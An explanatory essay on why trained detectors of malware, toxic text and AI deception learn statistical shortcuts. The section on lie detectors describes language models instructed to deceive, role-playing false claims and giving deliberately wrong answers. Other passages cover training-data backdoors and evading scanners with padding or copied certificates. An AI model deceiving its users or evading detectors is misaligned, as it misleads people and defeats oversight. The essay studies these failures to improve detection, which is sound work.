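# Why classifiers trained to detect malicious behaviour learn statistical shortcuts instead of the human concept

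## How a detector learns from labelled examples

A detector of malicious behaviour sorts inputs into malicious and benign. Antivirus products run detectors on program files, network monitors run them on traffic, and companies that offer language models run them on the prompts people type. Many of these detectors are trained classifiers. Engineers collect examples, label each one as malicious or benign, and use a learning algorithm to find a rule that reproduces the labels, rather than writing the rule themselves.

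The rule a detector learns may differ from the one people had in mind. If the malicious examples in the training data happen to share an irrelevant feature, a detector that responds to that feature will classify nearly all of them correctly. It will go wrong later, when it meets malicious examples that lack the feature or harmless ones that have it. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

### Training

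Suppose a scanner takes program files as inputs and records two properties, or features, of each. The first is whether the file encrypts the user's documents without permission when run on an isolated machine. The second is whether the file is packed, meaning compressed or encrypted so that it unpacks itself when run. Honest publishers pack files to shrink downloads or hinder copying, while malicious authors do it to hide the contents from scanners. A real detector uses far more features, or extracts its own from the raw bytes, but two are enough to show how a detector learns.

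Suppose a company has 1,200 files, half of them malicious, which an analyst has labelled 1 for malicious or 0 for benign. The company shuffles the files, sets 200 aside and trains a detector on the other 1,000. Of the 500 malicious training files, 480 encrypt documents and 480 are packed. Of the 500 benign ones, 20 encrypt documents, as a backup tool might, and 20 are packed. The detector could therefore label 960 of the 1,000 training files correctly using either feature alone.

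The scanner turns the two features into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(a × behaviour + b × packed + c)

Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training looks for values of a, b and c that make a measure of error, the training loss, small. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which is −ln(score) for a malicious file and −ln(1 − score) for a benign one. For a malicious file, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

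With a, b and c all at zero, every file scores 0.5 and the average loss is 0.69. An optimiser, the procedure that adjusts these values, then calculates how a small change in each one would affect the loss. For the behaviour weight a, each of the 480 malicious files that encrypt documents contributes 0.5 towards raising the weight, and each of the 20 benign ones contributes 0.5 towards lowering it. Averaged over all the training files, the net contribution is 0.23 towards raising it. The calculation for the packing weight b gives the same result, so the optimiser raises both weights by the same amount. It then recomputes the scores and repeats the cycle until the loss stops falling.

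The loss depends only on scores and labels, not on why the analyst called a file malicious, so using any feature that goes with the label will lower it. Larger models often rely on one feature more than another, depending on each feature's predictivity (how often it alone gives the right label in the training data) and availability (how easily the learning algorithm can extract and use it).

### Measuring the result

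To find out whether the scanner works on files that weren't in its training data, the company runs a held-out test on the 200 files it set aside. Because the company shuffled the files before splitting them, these 200 differ statistically from the training files only by chance.

In the extreme case, a scanner looks only at packing. It flags 96 of the 100 malicious files in the test and 4 of the 100 benign files. It therefore sorts 192 of the 200 files correctly, an accuracy of 96%. Its recall, the share of malicious files it catches, is 96%, and its false-positive rate, the share of benign files it wrongly flags, is 4%. A scanner that looked only at behaviour would get the same three figures.

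All three depend on a threshold, the score above which the scanner raises an alarm. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not. It is the chance that a random malicious input scores above a random benign one. If two malicious files score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign files score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six malicious-benign pairs. The malicious file scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5.

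These figures can make a detector look better than it is when malicious inputs are rare. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, describe a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If there is one malicious input for every hundred benign ones, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. Accuracy is the least informative measure here, since a program that calls everything benign would be right 99% of the time. The same researchers trained Drebin, a known method for detecting Android malware, on two collections with the same benign apps but malicious apps from different sources. Accuracy was similar, at 99.4% on one and 98.0% on the other, but recall was 96.4% on the first and only 84.6% on the second.

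### Core features and shortcut features

Encrypting someone's documents without permission is part of what people mean by malicious, so it is a core feature. Packing is a shortcut feature, which means it correlates with the label in the collected data but is not part of the concept. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a shortcut feature typically predicts the label well on the training data and on test data from the same source, but poorly on data from elsewhere.

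A shortcut can fail under a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a detector was trained on and those it later receives. Suppose the company installs its packing-only scanner at a firm whose honest suppliers pack 40 programs in every 100, at a time when malicious authors have cut back to 60 in 100. Recall drops from 96% to 60%, and the false-positive rate rises from 4% to 40%. The behaviour-only scanner performs as before, provided malicious programs still encrypt documents as often as they did. The packing-only scanner misclassifies files where packing and malice disagree, which are unpacked malware and packed honest software. These files are called the minority group because they made up only 40 of the 1,000 files in the training collection. The other 960, where the shortcut agrees with the true label, are the majority group. The shift increases the minority group's share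 from 4% to 40% of files.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to organise the field's terms, gives a more formal definition. For a given task, people regard some input features as relevant. A correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, even if it is perfect. The correlation becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. The 480 packed malicious files therefore make a shortcut possible, but a detector trained on them may not learn to rely on packing.

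The definition depends on a human judgement about which features are relevant, and the data cannot supply that judgement. Arp and colleagues point out that a correlation that is spurious in one setting may be a valid signal in another. If a company bans packed programs and wants a tool to enforce the ban, packing is the feature the tool should detect, even though the files and their features would be the same as for a malware detector. Whether a program encrypts documents would be irrelevant to that tool.

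### Three neighbouring problems

People often confuse shortcut learning with overfitting. An overfitted scanner might store the fingerprints of the 500 malicious training files and flag only exact matches. It would make no errors in training, but it would fail the held-out test because it would miss every new malicious file. A scanner that relies on a shortcut passes that test, because the 200 held-out files came from the same collection as the training files and contain the same accidental pattern.

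In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the objects were. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures with the same arrangement cannot show which one the network learned. The outcome also depended on the type of network, since a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could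 not have taken this shortcut.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a trained model give the wrong answer. An attacker might add meaningless bytes to a malicious file, testing different bytes against the scanner until the file's score falls below the threshold. Shortcut failures can happen without an attacker, as when an honest publisher starts packing its software and sets off the packing-only scanner. The two problems overlap, because an attacker who learns of the shortcut can evade the scanner by not packing. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that adversarial examples result at least partly from shortcut learning, because the tiny alterations change patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label in the training data.

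A backdoor is a shortcut that someone planted on purpose. The attacker adds a few doctored examples to the training data, such as malicious files that all contain a certain string and are labelled "benign". The trained detector behaves normally on ordinary files but labels any file containing the string benign. In the terms of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the string is an extra input feature that is spuriously correlated with the label because an adversary distorted the sampling. The learning process is the same as with packing, but the attacker knows the trigger and can hide it from everyone else, so a held-out test on clean files will contain no example of it. Planted correlations can also be harmless, such as the watermarks the survey mentions, which developers train into a model to mark their ownership.

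### From Clever Hans to "shortcut learning"

The idea is older than machine learning. In the early 1900s a horse named Hans drew crowds in Germany by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, believed in the horse's abilities, and in 1904 a commission of experts found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he then tested the horse by showing him cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present had seen the card. In tests with large blinders, Hans was correct in 89% of the 56 trials where he could see the questioner and 6% of the 35 where he could not.

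Hans the horse took his cues from the questioner's movements. He began tapping when the questioner bent forward slightly after posing a problem, and stopped when the questioner's head jerked up slightly at the right count. Questioners, including von Osten, made these movements involuntarily. In an ordinary performance the questioner knew the answer, so more performances of the same kind would have added to Hans's reputation without revealing the cues.

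Machine-learning researchers borrowed the name "Clever Hans" for models that give correct answers on the basis of the wrong features, and have since applied it beyond labelled data. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports the effect in models that learn what normal data look like and flag departures from it. It attributes the effect less to the data than to the structure of the models, which left them unable to pick up the relevant features. Other groups had meanwhile studied much the same problem as "dataset bias" or "covariate shift". In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues grouped this work under the term "shortcut learning", which is still used alongside other terms. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, prefer "spurious" because the link between such features and the labels tends to change when real-world data shift. A paper from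 April 2026 lists three of these names in its title, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), and the full title adds a fourth.

Many introductions to the subject tell a story, probably untrue, about an army that trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks and discovered that it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions but identifies no primary source. The versions disagree about the decade, the country, the number of photographs and whether the tanks were photographed in sun or under cloud. The earliest printed version Branwen found dates from 1992. A likely origin is a talk in the early 1960s where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, by his own recollection, suggested from the audience that a tank-finding network was only separating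 bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. In some versions, the network fails on further photographs from the original batch, which would be overfitting rather than learning a shortcut.

Branwen also argues that the story exaggerates a real but uncommon problem, and that people who worry about it should have better examples. Geirhos and colleagues cite one, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. As for how common the problem is, Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 machine-learning papers from the leading computer security conferences and judged that spurious correlations affected a fifth of them. They could not tell for some of the others,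 because those papers did not try to explain what the detectors based their decisions on.

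## Why the labels do not state what people mean by malicious

Depending on the dataset, a label may record a vote among antivirus products, a crowd worker's opinion, or an instruction that researchers gave to a language model. Each of these correlates with malice only to some extent, so a detector that reproduces the labels perfectly will still be wrong wherever they differ from malice.

### What the score estimates

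Take all the files in the scanner's training collection that have the same feature values, and suppose that a share p of them carry the label "malicious". The scanner has no means of telling these files apart, so it gives them all the same score s. Their average cross-entropy loss is

−p × ln(s) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − s)

which is smallest when s equals p. A scanner that sees only packing will therefore settle on a score of 0.96 for packed files, because 480 of the 500 packed files in the collection carry the label "malicious", and 0.04 for unpacked ones. In general, training pushes the score towards P(label | features), the probability that an example with these features has the label "malicious". That expression contains a label and some features. Malice appears nowhere in it.

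Random labelling mistakes do limited harm. Suppose an analyst mislabels 5% of files, regardless of their content. A file whose features give it a probability q of being malicious then has a probability of 0.05 + 0.9q of being labelled malicious. This probability rises with q, so a detector that learned it exactly would still rank files in the right order. Mistakes that correlate with a feature do more harm. If the analyst had instead copied the labels from a product that flags packed files and no others, a scanner that checked only for packing would agree with all 1,000 labels, while one that classified every file correctly would disagree with 40. The correct scanner would also score lower on a held-out test labelled by the same product.

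What people mean by malicious depends partly on intent and permission, which may not be recorded in the file. An administrator installs a remote-control program to repair staff laptops, and a thief installs the same program to read a victim's mail. A detector that reads only the file must give both copies the same score because their bytes are identical. Fred Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, gave an early example of a virus that would ask the user's permission, compress a program to save disk space and attach itself so that the program unpacked when run. It would spread from file to file like any other virus, but its users would have agreed to everything it did.

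### Antivirus votes and app stores

Nobody can examine hundreds of thousands of programs by hand, so malware researchers usually take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs each submitted file through many antivirus engines. Dambra, Han and colleagues, in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (2023), built a collection of 67,000 malicious Windows programs this way. Every file had been flagged by at least two engines, and over 93% by at least 20. Some engines copy others, so the votes are not independent, and the software that turned them into family names had to discount the duplicates. The votes also change over time. When the researchers fetched new reports 54 days after they had finished collecting, 9.7% of about 239,000 files had moved to a different malware family. A file can change family and still be labelled malicious, but the changes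 show that vendors were still revising their opinions.

The votes also decide cases where people disagree about what counts as malicious. Of the malware families in the collection, 36% were grayware, which includes programs that are objectionable mainly because they show advertisements. Antivirus companies chose to flag these programs, so a detector trained on the files learns to classify them as malicious.

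To collect benign programs, Dambra and colleagues installed the packages of a moderated software repository on a clean machine and kept the program files that no more than three engines had flagged. The limit was meant to exclude borderline cases such as hacking and scanning tools. The collection is therefore least informative about the programs whose status depends most on who is running them and why. Arp and colleagues warn against removing examples with uncertain labels from test data, because the remaining examples no longer represent what the detector will meet. They recommend checking a sample of labels by hand and waiting to assign labels until the engines' verdicts have stabilised.

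Android researchers often use an app's origin as well. *On Benign Features in Malware Detection* (Cao, Badihi and colleagues, 2020) counted an app as benign if it had appeared in the Google Play store and no engine on VirusTotal had flagged it. Malware that Google had accepted and no engine had yet flagged would therefore also be labelled benign.

### Annotators' judgements

Companies that moderate online discussion need detectors for abusive language, which learn from labels given by people who read each comment. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. Raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Early classifiers trained on such comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements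 such as "I am a gay man".

The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of the comments in the researchers' test set were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, roughly 58% of the comments containing the word were toxic, and a classifier that saw only that word would learn to give it a score of about 0.58. This can happen even if every label is correct, because the word names people whom abusive commenters attack. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the team behind Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, audited its raters' labels for accuracy, but users still found that the classifier wrongly flagged comments with identity terms.

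In other datasets, the annotators' judgements depend on something besides how offensive the text is. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two sets of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among, but not unique to, African Americans. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller set and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one.

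A classifier trained on the smaller set wrongly classified 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. This did not show in its accuracy, which was higher on the African American English tweets (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because annotators had labelled most of them offensive and the classifier agreed. On a separate collection of tweets whose writers had reported their race, the same classifier was 1.5 times as likely to classify tweets by African Americans as offensive.

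The tweets in one dialect might have been more offensive on average, so these figures alone are not enough to conclude that the annotators were wrong. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on the labelling. They gave 1,351 tweets to separate groups of crowd workers and asked whether each tweet could offend anyone, counting "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Workers who saw only the text rated tweets in African American English 0.55 on average. Those who were also told the likely dialect, or were asked to consider the author's likely race, rated them 0.44. The lower rating isn't necessarily the correct one, because some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of the workers were white. But the words had not changed, so the label must depend partly on what annotators know or assume about the speaker.

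In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and also found systematic racial bias with all five. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 follow-up by Sap's group, in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. Annotators with different beliefs could therefore produce different training targets from the same tweets.

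Replacing the annotators with language models doesn't remove the problem. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote each of 20 short messages in both standard American English and African American English, keeping the content the same. Of 19 models from nine organisations, 18 rated the African American English versions as toxic more often. The average gap was a modest nine percentage points, and 20 messages are a small sample. Still, the agreement among models suggests that switching from one to another would probably leave the same bias in the labels. Törnberg adds that the usual check, comparing a model's labels with human ones on a small sample, is unlikely to reveal this bias.

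### A model that lies on instruction

Labels are hardest to obtain when the malicious party is itself a language model. To detect when a model tries to deceive its users or developers, researchers often train an activation classifier, a simple classifier that takes as input the model's internal values while it answers. Training one requires examples of deception. Current models seldom deceive in ways that researchers can confirm, so researchers tell a model to deceive.

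*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a setting in *Liars' Bench*, a public collection of model transcripts, in which a user asks whether a statement is true and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered incorrectly about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. This rule excludes honest mistakes, but it cannot distinguish a model that intends to mislead from one that is following an instruction.

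Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to evaluate a detector of strategic deception. They use the term for a system systematically trying to create a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Labelling a transcript as strategic deception therefore means making a claim about the model's beliefs and aims, and much apparent deception has a simpler explanation. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may have learned a reflex, like an opossum playing dead, without trying to influence what Alice believes.

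A model may also give a false answer because it is role-playing. In one test, a system prompt tells the model to play a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but added stage directions about its rigid posture and unflinching gaze. The answer counts as dishonest under the test's rules. Smith and colleagues think the model may have been writing fiction at the user's request, and so not deceiving anyone. In another test, a user said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do.

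A prompt may also change what the model believes. The researchers told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning and was hard to persuade otherwise. The instruction "pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect. The researchers take this as a sign that Gemini had accepted the new identity. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest, and the label "lie" would be wrong.

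*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines lying more broadly. It counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its ordinary role as an assistant, even when the model is playing a flat-earther on request, for the practical reason that users see the same falsehood either way. This makes the secret agent's reply a lie, although it may not count as deception under the stricter definition. A detector trained on one set of labels and tested on the other would score lower because the researchers disagree about what to count.

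The choice of stand-in affects what a classifier learns. If every truthful answer in the training data is also the answer the instructions called for, the labels "true" and "as instructed" agree on every example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this perfect aliasing. Training on either label produces the same classifier, and the data cannot show which of the two its score measures. The labels differ only when the instructions call for a false answer. On a yes-or-no task they are then exact opposites, so the classifier's AUC for truth and its AUC for obedience add up to one.

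Von Klinski and colleagues tested existing activation classifiers on questions where a correct answer could break an instruction and a wrong answer could follow it. They asked a model for a sum and told it to put the answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the classifiers scored below 0.4, where 0.5 is chance, so they tended to rank the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more truthful. The exception gave reversed scores on other tests too, so its success here is weak evidence that it detects truthfulness.

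Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the labelling problem. Researchers could label any statement the model knows to be false, regardless of intent, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could label a transcript deceptive only when the model states its intention to deceive in its reasoning. This is sound for current models, but it labels every unspoken deception benign and may train the detector to recognise written confessions instead of deception. Researchers could also train false beliefs into a model, but they would then have to establish whether the training worked. Finally, detectors trained on instructed lies may also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept this possibility, but object that nobody can test it without confirmed cases of strategic deception, and that a developer would want such a test before halting a deployment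 because of an alarm.

### Cohen's contradictory program

The proof that perfect virus detection is impossible does not by itself explain why detectors fall back on shortcuts. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs with a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose a procedure D could always determine correctly whether a program is a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D returns "not a virus". If D returns "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D returns "not a virus", the program spreads, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so no procedure can be right about every program.

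The proof rules out a perfect detector, but good detectors are still possible. Cohen points out that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it, and that defenders might accept some false alarms and misses to catch many viruses. Decades later, he told USC Viterbi, his former engineering school, that his first scanner looked for copies of his own viruses, and that he could always have written more viruses to defeat it.

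The proof also doesn't explain shortcuts. It applies equally to a rule that an expert writes by hand, without training data that could contain accidental correlations. It depends on a program built to contradict one specific detector, whereas the packing-only scanner fails on ordinary software. Shortcuts also arise where a perfect rule exists and is easy to state, as when the network learned the positions of stars and moons instead of their shapes. Finally, the proof concerns infection, which is narrower than malice. A perfect virus detector would still flag the compression program that asks permission and a compiler that compiles a new version of itself, because both meet Cohen's definition of a virus.

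### When is a predictive feature a shortcut?

A human analyst will reasonably be more suspicious of a packed program from an obscure download site than of an unpacked one from a large publisher. If packing and origin are evidence for the analyst, it seems odd to fault a detector for using them.

The answer depends on what the detector is for, as the company that bans packed programs illustrated. Arp and colleagues therefore advise developers to define the objective in advance and then check that the correlations a system has learned fit it. Their example is a network monitor trained on data in which many of the attacks came from one region. The monitor may learn a range of network addresses instead of a general pattern of attack. That would suit a tool for blocking one known group this week, but it would be useless against the same attack from elsewhere. An objective such as "detect malware"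 doesn't specify whose malware, over what period, or whether the malware writers will react. Developers of classifiers that read a written policy also have to spell the concept out.

Some features that people would not use are informative beyond the training data, which is a reason to doubt the common view that any such feature is a shortcut. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered training pictures very slightly so that an existing classifier mistook, say, a dog for a cat, and then labelled the picture "cat". To a person, the altered set looked full of wrong labels. Yet a classifier trained on it did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so the faint patterns must have carried real information about cats and dogs that also held for new pictures. Such features may still be a poor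 choice for security, since an attacker can change them without anyone noticing.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argued in *Competency Problems* that in language tasks no single word should reveal anything about the label by itself, because a word's contribution depends on its context. "Kill" in a request to a chatbot, for example, may refer to a person or to a frozen computer process. They therefore considered any correlation between one word and the label spurious. Eisenstein (2022) replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this rule is too broad, because nearly every word will correlate with the label to some degree. He used a toy grammar to show that a word may correlate with the label, and changing the word may change the correct label, but either can be true without the other. Someone who knows the subject has to judge which correlations threaten a system's reliability.

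In toxicity data, the strict rule treats the word "gay" and an insult alike, while Eisenstein's distinction separates them. Replacing "gay" with "tall" in "I am a gay man" leaves the sentence harmless, but removing the insult from an abusive comment may leave nothing abusive in it.

A security team can test a feature by asking whether it would still predict malice if the examples came from a different source, or if the circumstances in which people write and use programs changed. Packing does badly on this test, because packing or unpacking a program doesn't change whether it is malicious. The correlation depends on programmers' habits at a given time, and it varies between collections. Only 22% of the malware that Dambra and colleagues gathered used a recognised packer or similar protection, compared with 96% of the malware in the invented company's files. Encrypting documents without permission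 does well, because the encryption is itself the harm.

The analyst can still reasonably treat packing as a reason to unpack the file and look inside, and a tool that selects files for closer inspection could do the same. Packing becomes a shortcut when the tool's output means "malicious" and nobody looks further. An app's origin is a more mixed case. If a store removes malware, an app's presence there is evidence that it is benign for as long as the store keeps checking, and a detector that uses this evidence is in effect relying on the store's judgement.

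The answer also depends on which changes in circumstances the team considers. Cao and colleagues trained Drebin, the Android detector, on apps from 2016 and 2017, and it still performed well on apps from 2018 and 2019. One of the features it relied on was a function that spares users from logging in again, which appeared in 50% of the benign training apps and 2% of the malicious ones. Malware authors had little reason to include it in either period. But when the researchers added this feature alone to 4,404 malicious apps that Drebin had caught, Drebin classified 127 of them as benign. A feature can therefore keep working on later apps but fail once attackers copy it, so a team that expects attackers to adapt has to include their likely responses among the changes it considers.

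## How collected data ties malice to irrelevant marks

Even if every label in a dataset is correct, the malicious examples may share a mark that has more to do with how they were made or collected than with malice. Researchers seldom draw both classes from the same source. They may take benign programs from an app store and malicious ones from an antivirus feed, or record attacks in a laboratory and ordinary activity in an office. Any mark that these differences leave more often in one class will help a detector reproduce the labels.

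### Examples from different places

Android researchers often get their apps from AndroZoo, an archive of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources, including Google Play and several Chinese app stores. The archive records how many antivirus engines flagged each app. Arp and colleagues calculated that about 80% of all apps in the archive come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten engines come from Chinese stores. A researcher who samples benign and malicious apps by engine count alone will therefore get benign apps mostly from Google Play and malicious apps mostly from Chinese stores.

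This effect explains the two Drebin results described earlier. Each collection contained 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps, each flagged by at least ten engines. The malicious apps came from two Chinese stores in one collection and from Google Play in the other. Drebin's recall was about 12 percentage points lower when the malware came from Google Play. The recall of a second detector, OPSEQS, which uses sequences of program instructions, fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. Accuracy barely changed for either detector because only one app in eleven was malicious.

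The address play.google.com was among the five features that Drebin treated as the strongest signs of a benign app. The address gives some indication of which store an app was written for, and in the collection with Chinese malware, the store predicted the label almost perfectly.

The drop in recall is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the address is, because changing the source of the malicious apps also changed the apps themselves. Malware on Google Play has passed Google's own checks and may be harder to recognise regardless of where it is collected. OPSEQS lost more recall than Drebin, although it analyses instructions and does not use web addresses. Apps from the Chinese stores may also share code that reveals their origin, but the experiment cannot distinguish that explanation from the malware being harder to detect.

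Many other collections have the same weakness, including the Windows programs that Dambra and colleagues gathered. Public sets of prompts for training chatbot safeguards often contain only attacks or only harmless requests, so combining two of them can mean that every attack comes from one source and every harmless request from another.

### Habits of honest and malicious authors

Honest and malicious authors also prepare their programs differently, and packing is one example. Mohammed and Zhang (2026) examined what a detector learns as packing becomes more common among benign files in *Beyond the Wrapper*. They built six sets of 8,792 files each from a collection of 33,681 packed malicious programs, 12,647 packed benign ones and 4,396 unpacked benign ones. Half of every set was packed malware and the other half was benign. The packed share of the benign half rose from 0% in the first set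 to 100% in the sixth, in steps of 20 percentage points.

Packing alone therefore gives the right label for every file in the first set, and for 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of files in the next four. Every file in the sixth set is packed, so packing cannot distinguish malicious files from benign ones there. No set contains unpacked malware, because the source collection had none. A detector could treat every unpacked file as benign without making an error in training, and the experiment cannot show how it would handle unpacked malware.

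Mohammed and Zhang trained TabNet, a neural network, five times on each composition, reaching at least 90% accuracy each time. They approximated each trained network with a small decision tree to find its most important features, then looked up those features in the program files. By their count, 85–90% of these features were unrelated to malicious behaviour.

In four of the five runs on the first set, the most important feature was the string "QQSV". This is how a common sequence of machine instructions, which saves the contents of the processor's registers, appears when its bytes are read as text. Mohammed and Zhang traced the sequence to Microsoft's compiler. The string appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked benign files but in fewer than 400 of the packed malicious ones, because packing scrambles the code. The network had found a sign that a file was unpacked, and in this set the unpacked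 files were the benign ones.

When a fifth of the benign files were packed, the network switched to bytes from digital certificates. Software publishers sign their programs so that others can check who made them, and the signature is stored near the end of the file, outside the code. In one run on the third set, the leading feature was a six-byte certificate sequence that appeared in 67% of the packed benign files, 61% of the unpacked benign files and 4% of the malware. Certificate bytes were still the leading features in the sixth set. Balancing the data had made packing useless as a shortcut, but the network learned another difference between the classes that had little to do with what the programs did.

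A missing signature is reasonable grounds for suspicion, as is an app's absence from a store that removes malware. But the network only learned to detect bytes that certificates tend to contain, not to check whether a signature is valid. *Malware Through the Lens of Computer Vision* (Cardeira, 2026) describes a tool called Mangle that copies the certificates of legitimate programs into other files. A copied certificate would fail a proper check, but it could still contain the bytes the network detects.

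The 85–90% figure depends on what Mohammed and Zhang counted as behaviour. They included instruction sequences, some of which ranked among the important features, though usually below the certificate bytes. They also report that XGBoost, a detector built from many decision trees, relied on the same kinds of features. However, its reported importance scores on the first set match TabNet's to three decimal places in all five runs. Two such different methods are unlikely to produce identical scores, so this part of the comparison may contain a copying error.

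Most of the malware in Dambra and colleagues' collection was not recognisably packed, so packing was a much poorer guide to the label than in Mohammed and Zhang's first set. Across Dambra and colleagues' 670 malware families, the share of packed files in a family had almost no correlation (0.015) with how well a detector recognised that family from features of the file itself. A detector that relied heavily on packing should have done better on the heavily packed families.

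The detector still recognised packed malware, but it relied on different features. Short byte sequences accounted for 62% of feature importance on packed files and 49% on unpacked ones, while instruction sequences accounted for 8% and 23%. Dambra and colleagues think the detector was matching distinctive bytes that common packers leave untouched, for instance in file headers and data. Those bytes might identify a particular malware family or just the packer. The correlation doesn't show which, and because it covers only malicious files, it can't show whether the detector raises false alarms on packed benign software.

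### Residue from tools

A Windows program consists of sections, such as one for code and one for data, and each section has to fill a whole number of fixed-size blocks. The compiler fills any leftover space with "slack" bytes. These do nothing when the program runs, but a detector that takes in a file's raw bytes also receives them as input.

*Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much two such detectors, MalConv and BBDNN, rely on slack bytes. For each byte, the method adds up how strongly the score responds as the input changes in small steps from an empty file to the real one. The paper then calculates what share of the total response falls in each part of the file.

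| Detector | Files | Slack bytes | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 26% | 54% |
| MalConv | Malicious | 9% | 51% |
| BBDNN | Benign | 41% | 48% |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 11% | 55% |

Code always accounted for the largest share of the response, so neither detector relied on padding alone, but up to two-fifths of the response on benign files came from bytes that never run. The test used only 210 malicious and 210 benign files. All the benign files came from a fresh copy of Windows 11, so their padding may be typical of Microsoft's software rather than of benign software in general. The researchers also did not change the padding to see whether the detectors' classifications changed, so the shares suggest that the detectors relied on padding but do not prove it.

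A related problem affects detectors of security flaws in source code, which look for programmers' honest mistakes. The flaws that the neural network VulDeePecker looks for include code that writes more data into a buffer, a reserved block of memory, than the buffer can hold. Arp and colleagues examined 39,757 code snippets from its dataset, 26% of them labelled as vulnerable. Some buffer sizes appeared almost entirely in safe code, although a program can write too much into a buffer of any size. For example, 115 of 116 buffers of size 32 were in safe snippets, as were 96 of 100 buffers of size 1,024.

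It is less clear that VulDeePecker used these buffer sizes, because its designers replace numbers with placeholders such as INT1 before training, so the network never receives "32" or "1,024". Arp and colleagues found that it gave great weight to the placeholders and to brackets and commas, which are common in both safe and vulnerable code, and concluded that it was combining artefacts of the dataset. Two other findings support this conclusion better than the buffer sizes do. A simple linear classifier that counted three-token fragments, ignoring most of the code's order, detected 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, while VulDeePecker detected 81.8% at the same false-positive rate. The designers also cut each snippet to 50 tokens, which can remove the lines that determine whether the data fits the buffer, so a correct answer for those snippets has to come from something other than the flaw.

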